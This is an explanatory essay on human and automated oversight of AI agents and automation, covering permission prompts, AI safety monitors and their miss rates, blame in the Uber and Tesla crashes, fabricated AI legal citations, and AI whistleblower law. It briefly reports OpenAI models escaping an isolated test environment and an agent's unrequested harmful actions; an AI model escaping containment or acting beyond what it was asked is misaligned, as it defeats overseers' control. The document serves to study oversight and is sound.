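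Anthropic also put the commands through an automated check, another AI component that classifies actions as safe or unsafe. The check blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The company has since made it the default for many users in place of individual approvals.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at risk. Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so their work may have differed.

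Many people avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. At some point, 62% of users have bypassed the checks or told the program not to ask again before running shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people pay more attention when there are fewer decisions and each one matters. It doesn't measure safety, since users may reject a plan simply because they dislike it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a similar pattern in an earlier Anthropic study, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual.

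### Losing the skill to check

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper about the "ironies of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they must take over.

By this account, agents make the problem worse. The user is also the overseer, so the person who wants the task finished must also look for reasons to stop it. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, so people rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passed a test. Someone who started using agents before learning the work may never learn enough to check it.

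Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could favour that kind of output, which would make later oversight harder.

Tiredness is a different problem from loss of skill. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, which suggests fatigue or habit, and a break might help. Losing the ability to do the underlying work takes longer and is harder to reverse. There is little evidence so far that this happens to people who oversee AI agents, and much of it comes from other kinds of automation, self-reports and early studies of AI users. The feedback loop is plausible but has not yet been documented.

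Critics may reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it is still working. That difference is real, but people could still adapt to some extent. The experienced users who stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble may have done so.

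Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose some remedies for developers and others for deployers. A developer can group related actions so that the user reviews them together, and require explicit verification before a serious step. A deployer can schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. It can also plant errors to see whether the overseer catches them. A recruiter who misses several, for example, might need a rest or more training. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results to judge performance.

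Talking to colleagues also helps a person oversee well. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professionals develop their judgement by talking to each other, to developers and to the people their decisions affect. If a tool's output seems certain, a recruiter may stop asking a colleague about a puzzling CV, and both lose a chance to learn. Banks offers this as a theory. If it is right, someone who reviews rankings alone all day may have little chance to develop that judgement.

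### Setting limits in advance

If people can't usefully approve each action, they can decide beforehand what the agent may do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) calls this anticipatory oversight. Its example is a research-group leader whose agent sorts her email, drafts replies and books meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves every message, she gains little from the agent, but if she only looks at monthly patterns, she may find out too late that it has revealed a colleague's unpublished results.

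The overseer writes down rules and values for the agent to work within, and the conditions under which it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she reads its logs and its reasons for what it did, and revises the rules for the next round. Baum and colleagues compare this to a manager delegating to a subordinate. But a human subordinate picks up much of what the manager wants from training, conversation and experience of the organisation. An AI agent may not, so the overseer has to make more of it explicit.

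Baum and colleagues identify four places where oversight can fail, all of which could occur with a recruitment agent. The employer might forget to mention foreign qualifications when writing the rules (specification). The agent's software might turn an instruction to treat career breaks fairly into a rule that ignores all employment dates (translation). The agent might break a rule it received correctly (compliance). Or nobody might read the logs that show the problem (inspection).

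The main attraction of anticipatory oversight is that people do the work when they have time to think. Its weakness is that they must anticipate what might go wrong. The isolated test environment that OpenAI's models escaped from in July 2026 was a limit set in advance. Baum and colleagues accept that rules could create an illusion of control, and treat them as a complement to live intervention. Rules that tell a system when to stop and ask a person are useless if nobody is available to answer.

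### When another AI does the monitoring

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did, which raises the question of why a person should review them at all. The check blocked 937 of 1,053 commands. The testers blocked only six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%, so using both would have raised the total to 943, an improvement of about half a percentage point. Adding a tired person who approves prompts one at a time therefore does very little.

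The monitor still needs oversight. It missed 11% of the commands in that experiment and 7% of a set of synthetic attacks, even after Anthropic strengthened it with help from the safety company Apollo Research. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Given Anthropic's own results, that advice is likely to help only if people review a few important changes and have time to think.

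Using several monitors helps, but they can all miss the same kind of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst 30, while all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the figures don't show how much work it would take to separate them from real errors.

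People aren't necessarily good at spotting omissions either, as the experts in the teaching-video experiment showed. But someone who knows what should be there can ask for it. For example, a recruiter can ask why a list of nurses includes nobody from a local college that trains two hundred a year, even if no monitor has flagged any individual ranking.

People can also check some of the cases the monitor has passed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. It compared having staff review only the cases an AI had flagged with having them also look for errors in unflagged cases through ordinary review. If the AI detected fewer errors than the study mainly assumed, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with AI flags alone and 25 with the combined approach. If the AI found every error it was capable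 of detecting, the figures were 21 and 27. The combined approach still did better because the AI could not detect some kinds of error. The simulation used assumed success rates and did not test real caseworkers.

A person's duty therefore changes when AI does the monitoring. Somebody still has to choose the monitor, test it with known errors, decide which cases it must refer to a human, check a sample of the rest, and be able to switch off the system if the monitor fails. Most of these decisions belong to the developer or the employer. The recruiter has a smaller but more realistic duty to deal properly with the cases the monitor refers, read the sample, and report what looks wrong.

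### The UK committee's report

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has reached a similar view about where responsibility belongs. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026 after more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, lists the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections. The committee warns that AI systems are opaque and can cause harm quickly and on a huge scale.

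The committee objects that powerful developers are too free to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks or prevent harm. It wants responsibility to "sit with those who are best able to do so". The same reasoning applies within an employer, where the recruiter usually has less power than the managers who chose the tool and set the workload.

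The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline for the government to respond has passed without any commitments.

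## What does an individual overseer owe, and when is blame fair?

The EU's AI Act puts its oversight duties on developers and deployers. If a regulator finds that a recruiter gave two hundred approvals without reading the CVs, the Act lets it fine the employer but not the recruiter. The recruiter still has a duty, because they accepted a job that other people rely on.

How much a person owes depends on the role they accepted, what they know or could easily find out, and what they can do.

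### What good faith asks of one person

An overseer should learn what mistakes the system makes, because it is hard to spot them without knowing what to look for. A recruiter needs to read the vendor's instructions and ask which kinds of CV the vendor tested, but doesn't need to understand machine learning. The recruiter isn't at fault for not knowing that the vendor tested few foreign qualifications if the vendor never disclosed it, but is at fault for skipping the training session to avoid thinking about such problems.

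An overseer should also look at the case before approving the result. When the recruiter approves a ranking, they tell managers that a person has considered the case, so approving it without reading the file misleads managers even if the ranking is right. This duty takes very little ability, since any recruiter can open the file.

Doubts are worth writing down even when they are too weak to justify changing a ranking. A recruiter can note in fifteen seconds that the tool gave no credit for a nursing degree from Manila. One note proves little, but ten from different recruiters would give the employer good reason to call the vendor.

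When the evidence against a ranking is strong, the recruiter should override it. A hunch isn't enough, since the professionals in the European Commission's hiring experiment overrode even a fair system, partly to suit their own preferences. The recruiter should be able to explain the change to the applicant it moves down the list. If the employer has disabled the override, the recruiter can only report the mistake.

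Finally, an overseer should not pretend to do a task that nobody could do properly. At five minutes each, a recruiter can read 48 CVs in a four-hour afternoon. If a manager sends 200, the recruiter can read 48, say that the other 152 are unread, and ask what to do about them. Lawyers have similar guidance. In 2006 the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body for US lawyers, advised that public defenders with too many clients to represent properly must not take on more. If a supervisor won't reduce the load, the defender should go to someone more senior and, if necessary, ask the court for permission to withdraw from cases.

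A recruiter on a temporary contract has less protection than a public defender and may lose the job by refusing, so it would be harsh to blame the recruiter much for not refusing outright. Fear of losing the job is a weaker excuse for recording 152 unread CVs as reviewed, because that deceives the employer, who is the applicants' only protector.

### Is anyone obliged to do the impossible?

Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can", a principle associated with Immanuel Kant. It means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. By this principle, a recruiter has no duty to detect a bias that shows only across ten thousand applications.

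The principle does not necessarily excuse people who cause their own inability. Hart's sea captain may have been too drunk to save his ship, but he could have stayed sober. Philosophers disagree about whether such a captain still has a duty to save the ship or has only broken an earlier duty to stay fit for the job, but the answer makes little difference to whether he deserves blame.

Parts of a task may be possible even when the whole is not. Nobody can watch a screen for eight hours without their attention drifting, but most people can put their phone away, take the breaks they are offered, and tell a supervisor when they are too tired to go on.

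An employer that sets an impossible task still has to make sure somebody checks the CVs, which it can do by hiring more recruiters or using the tool for fewer jobs.

Overseers who don't realise that a task is beyond them are harder to judge. If nothing has gone wrong so far, someone may believe they can stay alert for hours. Employers have less excuse for believing this, because they can read the research on attention and watch many people do the job.

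### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people tend to blame whoever was nearest. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, "at the expense of the nearest human operator", who takes most of the moral and legal blame despite having had limited control over what happened. A company may arrange this deliberately, or it may happen by accident, partly because of how journalists report disasters.

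One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that showed the water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also known for weeks that a pipe was causing trouble, and had kept the reactor running. Newspapers still blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident.

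Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse but objects to treating those actions as the whole explanation. An operator can therefore deserve some blame and still receive blame that belongs to others. How much blame is fair in each case depends on how much control the operator had and how they used it.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Elish opens with a death in Tempe, Arizona, for which prosecutors had not yet charged anyone. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself around a set route while Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing.

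The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not determine legal fault, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where investigators concluded she had put her phone. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her account was streaming a television show throughout. She looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

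Vasquez told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no sign of this. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at company messages on a work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

Uber relied heavily on its driver to prevent crashes. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for a second in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system on,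 the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the company's ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Violations by so many drivers were a red flag about the job as well as the drivers. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, although she had completed the route 73 times.

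The NTSB wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and worse at it when failures are rare. It still named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the collision. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe*, 2019). In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green finds the agency's ranking of causes inexplicable, because so many routine trips over the same route were bound to dull a driver's vigilance.

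Green's objection would be decisive if Vasquez had been watching the road and her mind had wandered, because it would be unfair to blame someone for that on a seventy-third trip. But if the investigators were right about the phone, she chose to do something that made the job impossible and could easily have chosen otherwise, so some blame was fair. Uber deserved blame too, because it knew that drivers were using phones and could have done something about it. When it resumed testing nine months later, it put two people in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera system that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

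Prosecutors charged only the driver, Vasquez. The county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. Polk (2019), the attorney there, concluded in a short letter, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, and returned the case for further review. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only" (NHPR). Her lawyer replied that a crash had only been a matter of time because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*).

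### A jury divides the blame

A civil jury can divide fault by percentage, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla* between a driver and the company that made his car.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to keep watching the road. WYSU (2025) reported that McGee told police he had dropped his phone and looked down. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

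In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that drivers who ignored repeated warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot, but they could turn it on again by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs said that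 a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, but Tesla called that opinion speculative.

In the pretrial opinion, the judge also mentioned a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Tesla meant this as advertising, but it is a fair description of a moral crumple zone.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

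The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups make the case for blaming the driver alone in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). The driver, McGee, was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and the groups argue that no car of 2019 could have prevented the consequences. They say companies may stop adding safety features if adding one makes them liable for leaving out others. They also warn that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane might brake for phantom ones and be hit from behind.

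These are reasonable objections to requiring new braking technology. They are weaker against a longer lockout, which would have needed no new sensors. Tesla's system had already caught this driver 23 times, so his inattention was foreseeable.

Vasquez had a clearer duty than McGee, because Uber had trained her and paid her to watch the road. But Uber also controlled her shifts, her car and whether anyone sat beside her, while Tesla controlled only the product and its marketing. If a jury had been asked to divide the fault for the Tempe crash, it might well have assigned Uber more than the 33% assigned to Tesla.

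Chance also affects who pays. Marquette Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault, as McGee was, would recover nothing, so Tesla might have paid nothing for the same design if he had been the victim.

### Lawyers who did not check

Lawyers have unusually clear rules about checking AI. A lawyer who signs a court filing personally vouches for it, and a judge can punish that lawyer directly. In July 2024, the ABA applied the profession's existing rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers have to understand the benefits and risks of any such tool they use and keep up as these change (Law360, *ABA's 1st Generative AI Opinion Points Attys To Ethical Duties*, 2024). They also have to know the tool's limitations and not rely on unchecked output (Today's General Counsel, *ABA Issues First Ethics Opinion on Lawyers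 Using Generative AI*, 2024). The opinion is advisory, and the amount of checking it calls for depends on the tool and the task.

A lawyer who reads a real case and misunderstands it has made an honest mistake, the kind that opponents often point out and judges rarely punish. Citing a case without opening it neglects the duty, even if the case turns out to exist.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's suit against an airline. Steven Schwartz, one of the passenger's lawyers, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases, and it made them up. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that LoDuca did not review the cases because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. He was in much the same position as a recruiter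 who approves a ranking without reading it.

In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to notify the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. Reed Smith's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* reports that he saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool but stressed that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" over what they file.

Castel had raised the possibility of sanctions himself, so under the rule in New York's federal courts he normally had to find bad faith to impose them. "Poor and sloppy research" would have been unreasonable but not bad faith, according to the Louisiana Law Blog. Castel found bad faith because of the lawyers' later conduct. The airline questioned the cases on 15 March, and in April the court ordered the lawyers to produce them. They filed text that ChatGPT had generated and did not begin to admit the truth until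 25 May. LoDuca also got extra time by falsely telling the court he was on holiday. Castel found "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements", and wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the truth early.

Conscious avoidance means suspecting that something is wrong and taking care not to find out. A recruiter would be guilty of it if three applicants reported that the tool had ignored their degrees and the recruiter kept approving its rankings without opening a file. This is more than carelessness, even though nobody has lied.

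The High Court in London made similar distinctions in June 2025, when it decided *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun* together. In *Ayinde*, a very junior barrister had cited five cases that did not exist and denied using AI to find them. The judges concluded that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or lied about using AI, which was serious enough to justify proceedings for contempt of court. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI. His failure to check it was serious, but it fell short of contempt because nothing showed that he knew the cases were false. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators.

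In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* over a brief containing invented quotations and other misstatements. The judges wrote that lawyers could no longer plead ignorance of the risks of AI, if they ever could. They added that they would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

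Judges have good reason to treat lying about a check more severely than failing to do it properly. Checking takes time and skill, and a tired or inexperienced person may do it badly. Admitting that one didn't check takes neither, so the usual excuses about ability don't apply to the lie.

### When supervisors answer for juniors

US federal rules normally make a law firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations, as the *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* notes. The ABA's model rules require individual supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers follow the rules. Supervisors are responsible for a junior's breach if they ordered or knowingly approved it, or if they learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. Under Opinion 512, managers should also set clear policies on AI and make sure that staff are trained.

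Juniors remain responsible for their own conduct, even under orders, unless they are following a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question. This would be a sensible rule for recruiters too. If a manager decides that a two-year nursing diploma is equivalent to a degree, the recruiter can follow that decision without blame. But a recruiter told to mark unread CVs as read can't reasonably believe that this is proper.

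In *Ayinde*, the judges decided not to start contempt proceedings against the barrister, partly because those proceedings could not settle who had failed to train and supervise her or had given her work beyond her competence. The judges warned that in similar cases in future they would ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had fulfilled their responsibilities. The Tempe case also involved a junior person whose situation was shaped by other people's decisions, but the prosecutors charged only her.

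### Does naming a responsible person improve care?

The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to particular people. Supporters can argue that a task often goes undone when everyone is responsible for it, and that people take more care when they expect to explain themselves. The second point has some experimental support. In a 2000 study by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The tasks were simulations, so the effect may be smaller in a job that someone does every day for years.

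Critics reply that naming an overseer mainly tells people whom to blame. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the Act requires a person who can override the system, while "the systems penalize exactly that person". She also cites a report that OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to grade model answers they were supposed to grade themselves. Individual responsibility did not stop them, and the volume of work may have encouraged them.

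The legal cases don't settle whether holding people responsible for what they sign makes them check it. Lawyers have always had to answer for what they sign, but LoDuca signed without reading the cases cited, and many others have since filed documents citing invented cases. But nobody knows how many lawyers checked their citations because they had to sign. The signature also made it easy for judges to find the right person to question.

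Vasquez's case suggests why naming someone as responsible is not enough to make them careful. She knew that watching the road was her job, and company policy threatened dismissal for using a phone, but nobody was checking whether drivers obeyed. In the 2000 experiment, by contrast, participants expected to have to justify what they had done. Naming someone probably improves care when that person has the time and power to do the job and somebody regularly asks how they are doing it, but the critics are right about cases where those conditions are missing.

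An employer should name at least the recruiter who reads the CVs and the manager who decides how many the recruiter has to read. If the tool then wrongly rejects a qualified nurse, an investigator can ask whether the recruiter opened the file and whether the manager had left enough time to do so.

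## What should someone do who sees oversight failing?

A recruiter who notices that a CV-screening tool ignores foreign nursing degrees can move one nurse up the list, but can get the tool fixed only by telling someone with the power to fix it. Reporting such faults inside the organisation is therefore an ordinary part of overseeing. It is harder to say when an overseer should go over a manager's head or outside the organisation, and the law protects only some of the people who do.

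### When a duty to watch becomes a duty to speak

The philosopher Richard De George gave a much-discussed answer in his textbook *Business Ethics*, first published in the 1980s. He argued that employees may go public about a dangerous product if it threatens serious harm and they have raised the matter with their immediate superior, then as high as they can inside the company, without result. They are obliged to go public only if they also have evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that doing so will bring the necessary change.

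By this standard, a recruiter with a hunch about the tool owes the manager only a report. An analyst with a year of figures showing that hardly anyone over fifty reaches an interview may have to go further if managers have read the figures and done nothing. De George's conditions suit slow harms better than fast ones, because an engineer who finds on a Friday evening that a hacking test can reach the internet has no time to raise the problem with each level of management up to the board.

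Another philosopher, Michael Davis, objected in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that whistleblowers seldom know whether they will prevent any harm. He argued instead that people must speak up when their own work contributes to a serious wrong and silence would make them complicit. This fits overseers well, because other people trust the system partly because of their approvals. A recruiter who has approved two hundred of the tool's rankings has a stronger duty to report it than a colleague in accounts who only hears about it.

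Telling managers may not be enough. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that nobody was watching the latest models closely enough during tests. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. If that account is right, the two employees had met their duty inside the company, and the executives had a red flag to address. Whether the employees should then have gone to a regulator depends on how much they knew about the danger and whether a regulator could have acted on it.

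### Confidentiality and the right to warn

Employees owe their employer loyalty and usually sign a confidentiality agreement. Some of that secrecy protects other people, because the CVs a recruiter reads are private and a detailed description of a security flaw can help an attacker. Someone who reports a failure should therefore share only what the recipient needs to act on it. The recruiter can give a regulator the vendor's name, the dates and the pattern of rejections without handing over applicants' files.

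US law already protects some reports of this kind. Under a 2016 federal statute, a person isn't liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The exception doesn't cover telling a journalist or an outside expert, or reporting a danger that breaks no law.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about that last gap in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One signatory, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier risked nearly $2 million in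 vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI had backed down after press coverage.

The letter asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism of their handling of risk, and to support a culture of open criticism. It also asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Its most contentious demand was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. A company can fairly object that the employee alone would decide when those processes had failed. The objection is much weaker if the company has already provided an independent body that staff trust, since few people would then need to go public.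 Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was needed and said it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline".

### California's two tests

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, contains the first American whistleblower rules written for AI developers. A frontier developer may not silence or punish a covered employee for a disclosure if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

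Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for employees who believe "in good faith" that there is such a danger or breach. The company must send the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, withholding a report from any officer or director accused in it.

Suppose an engineer hears from a colleague that an isolated test environment has a way out to the internet, and sincerely believes that this could lead to a catastrophe. The engineer can use the anonymous channel on that basis alone. But if the engineer's name gets out and the company retaliates, the law protects the engineer only if they had reasonable cause, which means grounds that a sensible person in the same position would find convincing. Logs of outgoing connections would help a great deal,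 but a rumour might not be enough. The lower standard for the channel makes sense because the company can check a weak report with little effort. However, it leaves some people who use the channel as the law allows with no protection except their anonymity.

Catastrophic risk is a high threshold, requiring a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only above this threshold, but they leave out the second ground. That ground could be more useful, because an engineer who reports that the company skipped a test its published framework promised does not have to show that anyone was in danger.

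The law's larger weakness is that it covers few people. It protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover a salesperson at the same company who happens to find a hidden test result, or contractors, who do much of the testing and grading of models. Other employees in California can use the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality but not warnings about lawful dangers. The recruiter has to rely on that law too, because an ordinary employer isn't a frontier developer.

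Retaliation claims often fail for lack of proof, and SB 53 does help with that. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not because of her objections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. Under SB 53, an employee need only show that a protected disclosure was a contributing factor. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule probably would not have helped the executive, however, because child-safety concerns would rarely qualify as catastrophic risk.

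### The European test

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true at the time and covered by the directive. They keep this protection even if they were wrong. According to the preamble, their motives for reporting "should be irrelevant".

The directive covers far more people than SB 53. Besides employees, it includes contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees, volunteers, shareholders, former workers and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. Employers with 50 or more workers must generally provide an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People may also report straight to a public authority. They may go public if they have reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. They may also do so if they reasonably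 believe that the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, or that an authority would be unlikely to help.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. A worker at a developer of general-purpose models can therefore rely on the directive's protection when reporting that the company has neglected its duty to assess systemic risk. The worker can report anonymously through an online channel that the European AI Office opened in November 2025.

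The recruiter is in a weaker position until December 2027, because the Act's duties for high-risk hiring tools do not apply until then. The directive does not cover discrimination law, although some countries have extended their own laws to more subjects. If the recruiter approves rankings so fast that the tool in effect makes the decisions alone, the employer may be breaking the EU's restriction on solely automated decisions. The recruiter can report that now, because the directive covers data protection.

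### The American bill

The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress normally passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The defence bill was still before Congress in early December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

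The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal employees have had protection under those words for decades, and courts have not required a catastrophe. New York already protects private-sector workers who report such dangers to public health or safety. If an employee had warned the government in early 2026 that OpenAI's test environment was unsafe, the federal bill would have fitted the case well, but it is unclear whether current law would have protected the employee.

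Commentators differ in how they describe the bill's test for protecting whistleblowers. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin writes that whistleblowers need only act in good faith, and that independent contractors are covered. Sayidali and colleagues describe the test as reasonable belief and attribute the coverage of contractors to the amendment. The difference could decide a case, because an honest but far-fetched belief would meet a good-faith test but not a reasonable-belief test.

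### Why reformers dropped good faith

A law that protects only whistleblowers who report in good faith can exclude people who reasonably believe their allegations. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 originally required most whistleblowers to report in good faith. In *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004), an administrator had accused her manager of fraud. The employment tribunal found that she reasonably believed the allegations but had made them out of personal antagonism. The Court of Appeal agreed that she could lose the law's protection because of that motive, since good faith meant more than honest belief.

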